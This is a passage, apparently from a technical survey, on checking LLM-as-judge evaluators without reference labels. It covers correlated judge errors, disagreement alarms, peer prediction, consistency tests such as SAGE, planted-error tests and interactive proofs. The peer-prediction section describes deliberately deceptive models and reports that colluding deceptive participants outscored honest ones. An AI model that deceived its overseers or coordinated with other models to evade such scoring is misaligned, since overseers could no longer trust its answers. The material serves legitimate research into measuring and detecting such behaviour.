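Dawid and Skene's method recovered little of the lost accuracy and did worse than a plain majority vote on MNLI, as expected when its assumption of independence fails. Nobody can identify the best single judge without reference labels, so comparing the panel with that judge needs some care. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so a company that picked one at random would usually do worse than the panel.

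Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and on those a judge's "error" may be a defensible reading. Human disagreement does not fully explain the result, however, since the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Computing n_eff also requires reference labels to identify which verdicts are errors. Without them, a company can measure how often its judges agree, but not how often they are wrong on the same items.

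Other tasks show similar overlap. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses model judges to check product data for online shops, found that 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors were more strongly correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so a new prompt added less than a new model. The panel still outperformed each of its members. By contrast, in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where 15 models answered multiple-choice questions, the majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

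Using more accurate models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or architecture. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of those mistakes could be common to several models.

Agreement is more informative when there are many ways to be wrong. If several models solve a maths problem independently, their wrong answers will tend to differ, so a number that most of them reach is probably right. With yes-or-no labels, two judges that are both wrong always agree. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement between different models can outperform a trained grader of reasoning steps. The paper also finds that agreement identifies correct answers better when the models' errors are less correlated, and that sampling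 one model repeatedly tends to repeat its mistakes. No measure of agreement can detect cases where all the models give the same wrong answer, and the paper calls the probability of this the "shared-error floor".

In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, and all 14 then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. People had labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. All 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid items (a chart caption in the same paper gives 29%), and only 2% were caught by every judge. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so high overall agreement with people hid how much of it the judges missed.

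Jain and colleagues then tried to estimate each model's share of valid feedback from the judges' approval rates. As in the correction with a small labelled sample, each approval rate depends on that share and on two rates that describe the judge. Without human labels, the largest error in the estimates was 15.8 percentage points, even though 14 models and 14 judges gave 196 approval rates for only 42 unknowns. Human labels for one model's feedback reduced the largest error to about that of the best voting rule, and labels for five models reduced it to 1.2 points.

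Counting equations is misleading here, because very different values can produce the same approval rates. Suppose two models' feedback is valid 90% and 80% of the time, and a judge approves 95% of valid feedback and rejects 45% of invalid feedback. It will approve 91% of the first model's feedback and 87% of the second's. A judge that also approves 95% of valid feedback but rejects 85% of invalid feedback would produce the same approval rates if the models' feedback were valid 95% and 90% of the time. Changes in the judges' rejection rates can offset the same change in the models' validity rates across a whole panel, so adding similar judges does not remove the ambiguity. The human labels provided the information needed to remove it.

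Voting rules also depended on labels. After repairing badly formatted outputs, Jain and colleagues found that a simple majority vote had a maximum error of 4.8 points. They reduced this to 2.8 points by rejecting any feedback that at least four of the 14 judges called invalid. But they used the human labels to choose the threshold of four, and a company without labels would not know which threshold to use.

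### An alarm based on disagreement

Disagreement between judges gives weaker information but needs no assumption about independence. Suppose two judges give yes-or-no labels and disagree on a share d of the items. On each of those items, exactly one judge is right. On every other item, both are right or both are wrong. The sum of their accuracies is highest if they are right about everything they agree on, so

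p₁ + p₂ ≤ d + 2(1 − d) = 2 − d

and their average accuracy is at most 1 − d/2. The limit also holds with more than two labels, since at most one judge can be right when they disagree. In the earlier example, judges 1 and 2 disagreed on 26% of the items, so their average accuracy could be no higher than 87%. It was in fact 85%. If the company needs both judges to be at least 90% accurate and they disagree on more than 20% of the items, it knows that at least one of them falls short.

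Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, develops this idea into an alarm that goes off only when at least one judge must be failing. It is called "no-knowledge" because the user doesn't need to know the correct answers. The user sets a requirement, for example that each judge be right on more than half of the items of each true label. A program then checks every possible split of the items among the true labels. The alarm goes off if there is no split under which both judges could meet the requirement.

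The earlier paper by Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues contains an example in which the alarm works. Language models checked 281 answers to arithmetic problems. Mistral Large marked only 27 answers as incorrect, so it could have caught more than half of the incorrect answers only if there were fewer than 54. GPT-4 Turbo marked only 47 as correct, so it could have recognised more than half of the correct answers only if there were fewer than 94. Both conditions can hold only if there are fewer than 148 answers in total. There were 281, so at least one of the two models must have failed the requirement. The reference labels show that both did, with Mistral Large catching 11% of the incorrect answers and GPT-4 Turbo recognising 48% of the correct ones.

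The example in the 2025 paper is less convincing. It uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench in which GPT-4 and the benchmark's creators each chose answer A, answer B or a tie. The two graders disagreed on nine of the 25 (36%), so their average accuracy was at most 82%. Corrada-Emmanuel also reports that they cannot both have been right more than half the time on every label. The published counts do not support this, because both graders are right more than half the time on every label under the following answer key.

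| GPT-4's choice | Creators' choice | Comparisons | Possible true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3 | A |
| A | B | 2 | A |
| B | B | 10 | B |
| Tie | A | 1 | Tie |
| Tie | B | 6 | B |
| Tie | Tie | 3 | Tie |

Under this key, GPT-4 was right on all five A items, 10 of the 16 B items and all four ties. The creators were right on three A items, all the B items and three ties. The alarm should therefore have stayed silent. Votes by other human experts gave a different key, under which GPT-4 was right on 14 of the 25 comparisons and the creators on 15. Both graders failed the requirement under that key, and their average accuracy was 58%, far below the limit of 82%. These accuracies could not be worked out from the pattern of disagreement alone.

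The alarm also cannot identify which judge is at fault, and the lack of an alarm never proves that a judge is accurate. If two judges agree on everything, then d = 0 and the upper limit on their average accuracy is 100%. Both could be perfect, but by the inversion argument both could also be wrong about every item. Corrada-Emmanuel makes the same point about judges that fail in the same way. In the programming example, the invalid feedback that all 14 judges accepted would give the alarm no information.

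### Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

Peer prediction uses agreement in a subtler way, by rewarding each person according to how much their answer helps to predict someone else's. Economists developed it to reward honest answers that nobody can check, for instance in crowdsourcing. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) apply the idea to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, with and without seeing another's. The expert can be much weaker than the participants.

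If A_s is the answer under evaluation, its score is

S_s = Σ_t Σ_j [log Pr_j(A_t | A_s) − log Pr_j(A_t)]

where the sum runs over every other participant t and every expert j. Suppose an expert gives the other participant's answer a probability of 20% at first and 40% after reading A_s. The contribution to the score is log 2, or about 0.69. If the probability falls to 10% instead, the contribution is −0.69. In practice, the expert first sees three earlier questions with both participants' answers, so it can learn how one participant's answers relate to the other's. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) describes related scores, including one for which a language model judges how much information two answers share instead of which answer is better.

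The main theorem is about incentives. It assumes that participants and experts share a prior, so they agree on how likely every combination of the participants' private answers is. If each participant's reward is its score, honest reporting is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, which means no participant can expect to gain by changing its own reports while everyone else stays honest. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected reward.

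The proof shows that an honest participant's expected reward is the mutual information between its answer and the others' answers, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Altering an answer cannot increase this quantity, but swapping "yes" and "no" everywhere doesn't reduce it, so another equilibrium can give the same expected reward as honesty. Consider two participants with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, independent errors and equal numbers of both labels. If both are honest, they agree on 74% of the items and each earns an average of 0.12 per item. If one swaps its answers and the expert does not adjust, that participant earns an average of −0.38. If both swap, they again agree on 74% of the items and each earns 0.12.

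This is the mirror solution from the agreement equations. By the theorem, no strategy scores higher than honesty, but we need some further reason to expect honesty instead of its mirror image. "Honest" also means only that a participant reports what it believes, so participants who all share a false belief will score well by reporting it.

Models with different training data are unlikely to share a prior, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. Their second theorem lets priors differ, provided that all of them come independently from the same population and do not differ without limit. It uses two constants. I₀ limits how strongly two participants' answers can be associated under any one prior, and L₀ limits how far two priors can disagree about the probability of an answer. Honest reporting is then nearly an equilibrium, with probability 1 − δ, if the number of participants and the number of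 experts are both at least

(16(I₀ + L₀) / ε) · log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

Here |A| is the number of possible answers, and ε is the most that anyone can expect to gain by lying. For a question with four options, setting I₀ = L₀ = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 gives 1,474 participants and 1,474 experts. The main training experiment used four participants and one expert. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may work with far fewer people, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

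In that experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then recovered most of the lost accuracy by training it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using 120,000 pairs of answers and an expert with only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of an ordinary model judge worked less well, even when that judge had 7 billion parameters. The questions came from a set of 37,079 covering 85 subject areas, and the training used none of the reference answers.

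The researchers also tested whether the scores could separate honest answers from deliberately deceptive ones. Ordinary model judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked better as the size gap widened, even when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a misleading answer hurts a weak expert's predictions more because a weak expert depends on the answer it is shown, while a strong one can work out the answer itself.

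The results were uneven across models. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest version of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model outscored the deceptive version on 80% of the questions. When the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was the expert and judged a 7-billion-parameter one, the honest version scored higher on only 44%.

Scores can also be higher for honest answers without being higher for correct ones. In another test, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a 500-million-parameter expert but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one, so correct answers tended to get lower scores from the larger expert. The correlation was 0.24 for a 7-billion-parameter model used as an ordinary judge. Qiu and colleagues note that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low. When they averaged by subject, the correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.80 in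 mathematics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

Scores can also depend on whether honest participants are in the majority. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants scored lower than honest ones when there was only one of them, but higher when there were two or three. With a smaller expert, honest participants still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. The theorems cover a single participant that changes its reports, not a group that colludes.

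A user therefore has to pick an expert that suits the participants and the subject, and cannot tell from the scores alone whether the choice was good. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on a small set of tasks with known correct answers and keeping the one that performs best.

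## Tests of a judge whose right outcome is known in advance

A company can sometimes know how two labels should be related without knowing what either should be. Suppose it adds a blank line between two paragraphs of a West Frisian answer and asks the evaluator to label both versions. Blank lines are not among the six criteria, so both versions must have the same true label. If the evaluator accepts one and rejects the other, the company knows that one of the labels is wrong, even if it can't read Frisian.

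In the notation used earlier, the company applies a change T to an item x and knows how f(Tx) relates to f(x), because it chose T. Invariance tests use changes that leave the true label alone, such as a new layout or a paraphrase. Planted-error tests use changes that make an answer worse, so the label or score should fall. Transitivity tests leave the items unchanged and check whether several verdicts are consistent. If the judge rates A above B and B above C, it must also rate A above C.

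### Changes that should leave the verdict alone

The order in which a judge sees two answers should not change its verdict. If it picks answer A when A comes first and answer B when B comes first, at most one of these verdicts can be right. A judge that reverses its verdict in this way on a share s of the pairs therefore has an average error rate of at least s/2 over the two orders.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured such reversals for 16 judges. The median rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder test with objectively correct labels. Llama 3.3 70B reversed itself on 25.3% of the JudgeBench items, so its error rate must have been at least 12.7%. It matched only 66.4% of the reference labels, an error rate of about 34%. The swap missed most of the errors because a judge that makes the same mistake in both orders looks consistent.

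Passing one invariance test is also weak evidence that a judge will pass another. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability in the study (0.992), meaning it almost always repeated its verdict on an identical request, but it also had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges. The share of comparisons won by the answer in a given position was 19.2 percentage points away from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 12.5 points. Claude Opus 4.6 had a bias of only 0.4 points.

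The language of the instructions should not affect the scores either, provided that the judge understands both languages. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* tested this with four judges scoring the same texts from 1 to 5. Translating the instructions and rubric from English into the language of the text raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. The largest drop for a single language was 2.16 points, in Yoruba. The company could run the same test with English and Frisian instructions.

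An invariance test proves a fault in a judge only if the change should not affect the verdict, which is not always obvious. Chen and colleagues had a language model make 190 edits that were supposed to preserve the meaning of a scientific claim, but only 96 remained after three people checked them. The annotators agreed about changes of format, register and word order, but not about edits that made a sentence longer. Some of the padding added a new claim, such as "as is well known", so a judge that changed its verdict after such an edit might have been right.

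How a test is scored also matters. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a RAND Corporation tool that generates such tests. On student essays graded from 1 to 6, four judges averaged pass rates of only 35% to 52.5% on three layout tests. However, the tool counts a pass only when the judge's score equals the expected score. A judge that gives an essay a 4 in every layout fails every time if the expected score is 5, even though the layout made no difference. The results therefore mix instability with ordinary disagreement about grades. Each test also had only about ten items, and a judge that passes 5 out of 10 could have a true pass rate from 19% to 81%.

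### Verdicts that should fit together

Suppose a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking agrees with all three verdicts, so at least one is wrong. Checking for such cycles doesn't require changing the answers or deciding which is best.

A judge can easily pass this test by luck, though. If we ignore ties, three verdicts can come out in eight ways, and only two of them form a cycle. A judge that flips a coin for every comparison will therefore pass on 75% of such triples, and one that ranks all answers backwards will always pass.

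Ties make the test harder to interpret. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts a violation when a judge calls A and B equal and B and C equal, but prefers A to C. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, 15.22% of the small sets of answers examined contained a cycle or a contradiction of this sort, and ties caused most of the violations. The verdicts on A, B and C are contradictory if "tie" means exactly equal quality, but they may all be reasonable if it means that the judge sees no clear difference, because two differences that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

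Wang and colleagues also found that in 23.32% of pairs, the scores Llama gave the two answers separately conflicted with its choice between them. Their remedy uses the probabilities the model assigns to each possible verdict or score, while the usual method keeps only the most likely one. For comparisons, it adds the probabilities from both orders and picks the outcome with the highest total. The remedy cut transitivity violations to 4.40% and score conflicts to 14.89%. Agreement with the reference verdicts improved by 1.19% to 6.85%, depending on the model. Breaking ties removes contradictions even when the new verdicts are wrong, so only agreement with the reference verdicts could show that the judges had become more accurate.

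### SAGE

The most thorough test of consistency so far is SAGE, which *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* introduced in December 2025. It has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per question and 19,500 in total. A full run costs less than $7 with a cheap model.

Let y_ij be 1 if the judge prefers answer i when it sees i before j, −1 if it prefers j, and 0 for a tie. A consistent judge has y_ij = −y_ji. The local measure, intra-pair instability (IPI), is the share of the 15 pairs for which this equation fails. The global measure, weak total order violation (TOV), is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that must change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed.

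If the true verdicts fit some ranking, the judge has made at least as many errors as its TOV, so its error rate is at least TOV/30. Suppose a judge contradicts itself on three pairs, and changing one verdict in each pair produces a valid ranking. Its IPI is 3/15 = 0.2, its TOV is 3, and at least 10% of its verdicts are wrong.

SAGE has two versions. In the easy one, six models of very different ability wrote the answers, from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to Llama 3.2 1B. In the hard one, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers, so they are much closer in quality. The table shows five of the 13 judges, two panels that combine the verdicts of three models each, and a group of people. The last column is calculated from the TOV.

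| Judge | IPI, easy | IPI, hard | TOV, easy | TOV, hard | Minimum error rate, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 | 1.091 | 4.079 | 13.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.098 | 0.331 | 1.485 | 5.183 | 17.3% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 | 2.158 | 6.700 | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.164 | 0.502 | 2.496 | 7.865 | 26.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.221 | 0.573 | 3.410 | 8.869 | 29.6% |
| Panel of strong models | 0.067 | 0.245 | 1.022 | 3.897 | 13.0% |
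| Panel of weaker models | 0.116 | 0.400 | 1.769 | 6.448 | 21.5% |
| Human annotators | 0.145 | 0.332 | 2.239 | 6.523 | 21.7% |

Every judge did worse on the close pairs, and the average IPI of the 13 judges rose from 0.15 to 0.41. This matters for uses such as picking the best of several answers by one model, where the candidates tend to be similar. Each panel did 2% to 15% better than its best member. Debates among copies of one model usually did worse than the model alone. Having a judge write a rubric for each question and apply it to every pair lowered IPI by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%, which suggests that some judges had been changing their standards from one pair to the next.

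TOV, the global measure, is always at least 15 times IPI, because each pair with a reversal requires at least one change. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard version, that minimum is 15 × 0.250 = 3.75, nearly all of its TOV of 4.079. The global measure therefore adds relatively little, and swapping the order alone could find most of what SAGE detects.

The human figures can't be read in the same way as the models' figures. Twenty graduate-level annotators compared answers to a sample of 50 questions, and the researchers gave the two orders of each pair to different people so that nobody could rely on memory. A reversal can therefore mean that two people disagreed, whereas for a model it means that the same judge gave inconsistent verdicts. The paper concludes that human annotation is an unreliable gold standard. The IPI of 0.332 shows that a second person often reaches a different verdict on close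 answers, but it does not show that individual people are inconsistent. The human TOV of 6.523 exceeds 15 times the IPI by 1.5, a bigger gap than for any of the 13 models, which is also to be expected when people with different tastes judge different pairs.

SAGE's scores track accuracy among ordinary language models. Across the 13 judges, the rank correlation between error rates on RewardBench 2 and the SAGE measures was 0.890 for IPI and 0.879 for TOV. On a set of deliberately misleading answers, the correlation was about 0.8. The researchers needed the labels in those benchmarks to establish the link, and it may not hold in a new language or for a judge tuned to be consistent. A judge that called every pair a tie or always preferred the longer answer would get a perfect 0 on both measures.

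### Errors planted on purpose

Suppose a Frisian recipe tells the reader to heat the oven to 180 °C, and the company changes this to 356 °F. The rubric requires units that suit the culture, and an answer must meet all six criteria, so the altered answer is unacceptable even if the original was acceptable. The company has made a reference label without reading Frisian. It could also cut an answer off halfway or replace it with a Dutch translation, but it would need a Frisian speaker to plant a subtle grammatical mistake.

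*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a large test of this kind. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write answers to 500 prompts and then damage those answers in 22 ways, for example by changing 1987 to 1887, misspelling a word, using the wrong formula or ignoring a required format. Graduate students reviewed the results and counted an alteration as an error only if it deserved a lower score. The final set has 1,884 damaged answers and 516 harmless variations that serve as controls.

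The judges of the time missed more than half of the errors on average. When GPT-4 Turbo scored single answers and explained its scores, it gave the damaged version the same score as the original for 57% of the errors in long-form writing, 54% of the factual errors and 25% of the reasoning errors. Judges sometimes mentioned the error in their explanation but did not lower the score. With the correct answer as a reference, GPT-4 Turbo missed 11% of the factual errors and 4% of the reasoning errors, though here a miss meant that the damaged answer got full marks.

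A detailed rubric made GPT-4 Turbo less sensitive to both harmless variations and errors. It left its score unchanged for 96% of the harmless variations, up from 71%, and for 85% of the errors in long-form writing, up from 57%. This may be partly because the rubric used a three-point scale, which hid small differences. With the invariance test alone, the rubric would have looked like an improvement.

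Chen and colleagues found the same imbalance in newer judges. They edited scientific claims to go further than the evidence, and three people confirmed 246 of the 288 edits. For example, an edit might change a claim that a method "may improve performance" in one river basin to say that it improves performance in all basins. On average, seven judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the harmful ones. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after 56.1% of the harmful edits. The judges detected 44.5% of strengthened quantifiers but only 21.0% of deleted hedges, such as "may".

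Researchers can also plant errors in transcripts of AI agents. Dev and colleagues used GPT-4o to insert violations into 16 transcripts of agents handling harmful requests. Three judges recognised 14 of the 16, and Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 11. Reviewers had to correct the edits in 14 of the transcripts, mainly because safety training made GPT-4o less likely to write violations. These tests took a good deal of human work, even though nobody had to label naturally occurring transcripts.

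### Passing without reading the answer

A judge that always answers "acceptable" passes every invariance test, because its verdict never changes. Its accuracy is the share of answers that are acceptable, which could be 90% or 10%. Chen and colleagues describe a judge by S, the probability that it keeps its verdict after a harmless change, and R, the probability that it changes its verdict after a change that matters. The constant judge has S = 1 and R = 0. Chen and colleagues prove that a judge can have any combination of S and R, so even a perfect S puts no limit on R.

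An invariance test can therefore prove that a judge has a fault, but not that it is good. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) shows that this limitation is a problem in practice. The paper borrows the term "dark current" from light sensors, which can give a signal in complete darkness, to describe a judge's preference between two identical answers. It reports two tests on each of 102 questions from RewardBench 2. In one, the judge compared the benchmark's preferred answer with an exact copy and should have declared a tie. In the other, it compared the preferred answer with a rejected one of similar length and should have chosen the preferred one.

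Two Qwen models took both tests, each with a neutral prompt and a strict one. Neither model ever chose one identical copy over the other. With no failures in 102 trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/102), or 2.9%. To count as useful, a judge also had to choose the preferred answer often enough for the lower confidence limit to reach 75%.

| Judge and prompt | Preferences between identical answers | Correct choices | Lower limit | Useful? |
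|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 82.4% | 77.9% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 32B, strict | 0 of 102 | 58.8% | 53.9% | No |
| Qwen3.6 35B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 87.3% | 83.3% | Yes |
| Qwen3.6 35B, strict | 0 of 102 | 79.4% | 74.5% | No |

Switching from the neutral prompt to the strict one raised the number of ties Qwen2.5 declared from 1 to 67 in 204 comparisons between different answers, and reduced its wrong choices from 35 to 16. The strict prompt might therefore still suit a user for whom a wrong choice is much worse than a tie. Qwen3.6 missed the threshold by only half a point, which is little evidence that it is useless.

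gpt-oss-120b with the neutral prompt had the opposite result. It was clearly useful, with a lower limit of 85.3%, but it preferred one of two identical answers in 2 of 102 cases. That put the upper limit on its failure rate at 6.0%, above the 5% that the researchers allowed. In a larger test, another Qwen model showed no preference between identical answers on any of 485 questions and passed the usefulness test with both prompts. With the strict prompt, however, it chose correctly in only 58 of 154 comparisons about following precise instructions.

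The usefulness test relied on the benchmark's labels. Without labels, the company could run only the test with identical answers, which all four combinations in the table passed.

### From planted errors to natural ones

Planted errors expose a judge that always answers "acceptable". Suppose the company plants errors in 200 Frisian answers and its judge rejects 180 of them. A judge that always answers "acceptable" would have rejected none. But one that always answers "unacceptable" would have rejected all 200, so the company also needs answers it knows are good. Those are harder to make, because a good answer must meet all six criteria.

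If the company instead required the judge to accept the original and reject the damaged version, a perfect judge would fail whenever the original was already bad, because it would reject both. Chen and colleagues' R counts a change of verdict in either direction after a harmful edit, so a judge that reversed every correct yes-or-no label would have S = 1 and R = 1 with an accuracy of zero. A test that requires the verdict to go from good to bad rules out this mirror solution.

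The judge in the earlier example flags 34% of the chatbot's answers. If it rejects 90% of planted errors, and we assume that it catches natural errors equally often, its true positive rate is 90%. Its false positive rate is still unknown and could be anywhere from 0 to 34%. The chatbot's failure rate is then between 0 and 38%, and the judge's accuracy is between 66% and 96%. That range is wide, but without the test on planted errors it would have been 0 to 100%.

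The narrower range depends on the assumption that the judge catches natural errors as often as planted ones. Let w_k be the share of natural errors that belong to type k, and r_k the judge's detection rate for that type. Its overall detection rate for natural errors is

TPR = Σ_k w_k · r_k

Suppose the judge catches 95% of errors in units and 40% of errors in grammar. If the company plants equal numbers of both, it will measure a detection rate of 67.5%. If 80% of the chatbot's real errors are in grammar and the rest are in units, the true rate is 51%. The company cannot learn the shares w_k by planting errors, and it has no detection rate for types of error it did not think of. Doddapaneni and colleagues based their 22 categories on known weaknesses of language models, which makes the list more realistic but does not supply the shares for a particular chatbot.

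Some errors may also be harder to catch than others of the same type. If a test designer replaces "electricity" with "magnetism", the result contradicts what most models have learned. A chatbot's own mistake is more likely to be one that its training made plausible, and a judge with similar training may find it plausible too. Planted errors would then be easier to catch than natural ones. But a planted error can also be unusually subtle, like a single missing "may", so the test could either overstate or understate how well the judge catches natural errors.

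Usami and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of planted faults with other errors. They planted faults in short programs and proved that each fault mattered by running the programs on every permitted input. With the neutral prompt, gpt-oss-120b preferred the correct program to the faulty one every time, and Qwen3.8 did so 96% of the time. On the RewardBench 2 questions, where the worse answers were not made by planting a fault in the better one, gpt-oss-120b chose correctly 89% of the time and Qwen3.8 91%. The tasks and instructions also differed, so planting may not explain the gap. To measure the gap for its own judge, the company would need a Frisian speaker to find a sample of the chatbot's natural errors.

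## Interactive proofs: convincing a verifier that lacks the answer

When the company plants an error in a Frisian answer, it knows how the judge should respond because it made the error itself. Computer scientists have used the same idea since 1985 to check claims that the checker could not settle alone. In an interactive proof, a prover claims that a statement is true, and a verifier asks it random questions before accepting or rejecting the claim. The prover may know far more than the verifier and may be lying.

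Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) introduced the term "interactive proof" in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*. They compared an ordinary written proof to one in a book, which has to answer every possible question in advance, and an interactive proof to one explained in class, where listeners can ask questions.

One of their examples is about square numbers. If we square the numbers 1 to 6 and divide by 7, the only remainders are 1, 2 and 4. Suppose a prover claims that 3 is not one of these remainders. The verifier secretly picks a random number r from 1 to 6 and tosses a coin. It sends the remainder of r² on heads or 3r² on tails, and the prover has to say how the coin fell. Heads gives 1, 2 or 4 and tails gives 3, 5 or 6, so a prover that can recognise squares will always be right.

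Suppose the prover makes the same claim about 2, which is false because 3² leaves a remainder of 2. The verifier sends r² or 2r², and both give 1, 2 and 4 equally often. The number it sends contains no information about the coin, so any prover will guess the coin wrong half the time.

The verifier could list the squares if the divisor were 7, but in 1985 nobody knew an efficient way to recognise them when the divisor was hundreds of digits long and its prime factors were unknown. The verifier can still check the prover's answers because it has the result of its own coin toss. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the verifier needs to trust only the randomness of its coin.

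Babai (1985), in *Trading Group Theory for Randomness*, proposed a similar exchange in which the prover sees the verifier's coin tosses. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff expected secret tosses to allow proofs of more claims. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, reports later work showing that they do not, although a protocol may have to be redesigned to work with public tosses.

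### Completeness and soundness

An interactive proof needs two properties. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true claim will convince the verifier, either always or with very high probability. Soundness means that no prover is likely to convince the verifier of a false claim. The soundness error is the highest probability that any prover, however powerful, could do so. In the example with squares, the soundness error is 1/2 for one question and 1/1,024 for ten.

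The verifier's questions must be random, because a prover that could predict them could write down all its answers beforehand, and the exchange would be no more powerful than a written proof. With random questions, the method covers a wide range of problems. According to Babai, Fortnow and Lund, researchers have shown that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would take far too long.

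All of these problems have exact definitions, which the verifier can use to make up questions and mark the answers. In the example, it only had to square and multiply. The company has no similar procedure for questions about Frisian grammar.

### The graph-isomorphism protocol

A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose everyone can see the graphs G₀ and G₁, and a prover claims to know a renumbering φ that turns G₀ into G₁. It could send φ, and the verifier could check it line by line. Goldreich and colleagues describe how the prover can convince the verifier while keeping φ secret. Each round has four steps:

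1. The prover picks a random renumbering π, applies it to G₁ and sends the resulting graph, H.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and asks for a renumbering that turns either G₀ or G₁ into H.
3. If the question is about G₁, the prover sends π. If it is about G₀, the prover sends the renumbering that applies φ and then π.
4. The verifier applies this renumbering to the graph it asked about and checks that the result is H.

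For example, let G₀ have the lines 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, and let G₁ have the lines 2–4, 4–1 and 1–3. The table shows where each renumbering sends each point.

| Point | φ (G₀ to G₁) | π (G₁ to H) | φ then π (G₀ to H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The prover sends H, which has the lines 3–1, 1–2 and 2–4. If the verifier asks about G₀, the prover replies with the last column, which turns 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4 into those lines. If the verifier asks about G₁, the prover replies with the π column, which turns 2–4, 4–1 and 1–3 into the same lines. Anyone could find φ for graphs this small by trying all 24 renumberings, so a real use would need graphs for which the search is hard.

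A prover that doesn't know φ can try to guess the question. If it expects to be asked about G₀, it renumbers G₀ at random and sends the result as H. Half the time the verifier asks about G₁ instead, and the prover has no answer. It therefore passes three rounds with probability 1/8, and 20 rounds with probability less than one in a million. If the two graphs are not isomorphic, no H can match both, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can't do better. De Wynter's No-Data Algorithm also questions an evaluator in rounds, with a claimed error of 1/4.

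The prover has to send H before it receives the question, because otherwise it could always renumber whichever graph the question was about. A message that binds the prover in this way is called a commitment. In other protocols, the commitment must also hide its contents. For example, the prover might commit to a secret bit so that the verifier can't see it yet and the prover can't change it.

The chance that an accepted claim is false depends on how common cheats are as well as on the soundness error, so a soundness error of 1/8 does not make that chance 1/8. If half of all provers are cheats and the rest are honest, then 1/9 of those that pass three rounds are cheats. If 90% are cheats, the share rises to 53%.

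### What passing shows about knowledge

If two graphs are isomorphic, a suitable renumbering exists whether or not the prover has it. The protocol also shows that the prover has it, because the answers to both questions about the same H reveal φ. In the example, the last column sends point 1 to 3, and π sends point 2 to 3, so φ must send 1 to 2. The same reasoning gives φ for the other three points.

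In a real exchange the verifier gets only one answer for each H. But if the prover is a program, someone could save its state after it sends H, ask about G₀, restore the saved state and ask about G₁. A procedure that recovers the secret in this way is a knowledge extractor. Bellare and Goldreich (1992) found the usual formal definitions unsatisfactory and proposed what became the standard one in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*. Roughly, a protocol is a proof of knowledge if an extractor can efficiently recover the secret from any prover that passes more often than guessing would allow.

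For graph isomorphism, that threshold is 1/2 per round. A prover that passes 90% of single rounds must be able to answer both questions for at least 80% of the graphs it sends. It can pass at most half the time on the others, and 80% plus half of 20% is 90%. The extractor therefore needs only a few attempts.

An evaluator's claim is similar in that a true labelling exists and the question is whether this evaluator knows it. But anyone can check an extracted φ against the two graphs, whereas if an extractor recovered everything an evaluator believed about Frisian grammar, the company would still not know whether those beliefs were correct.

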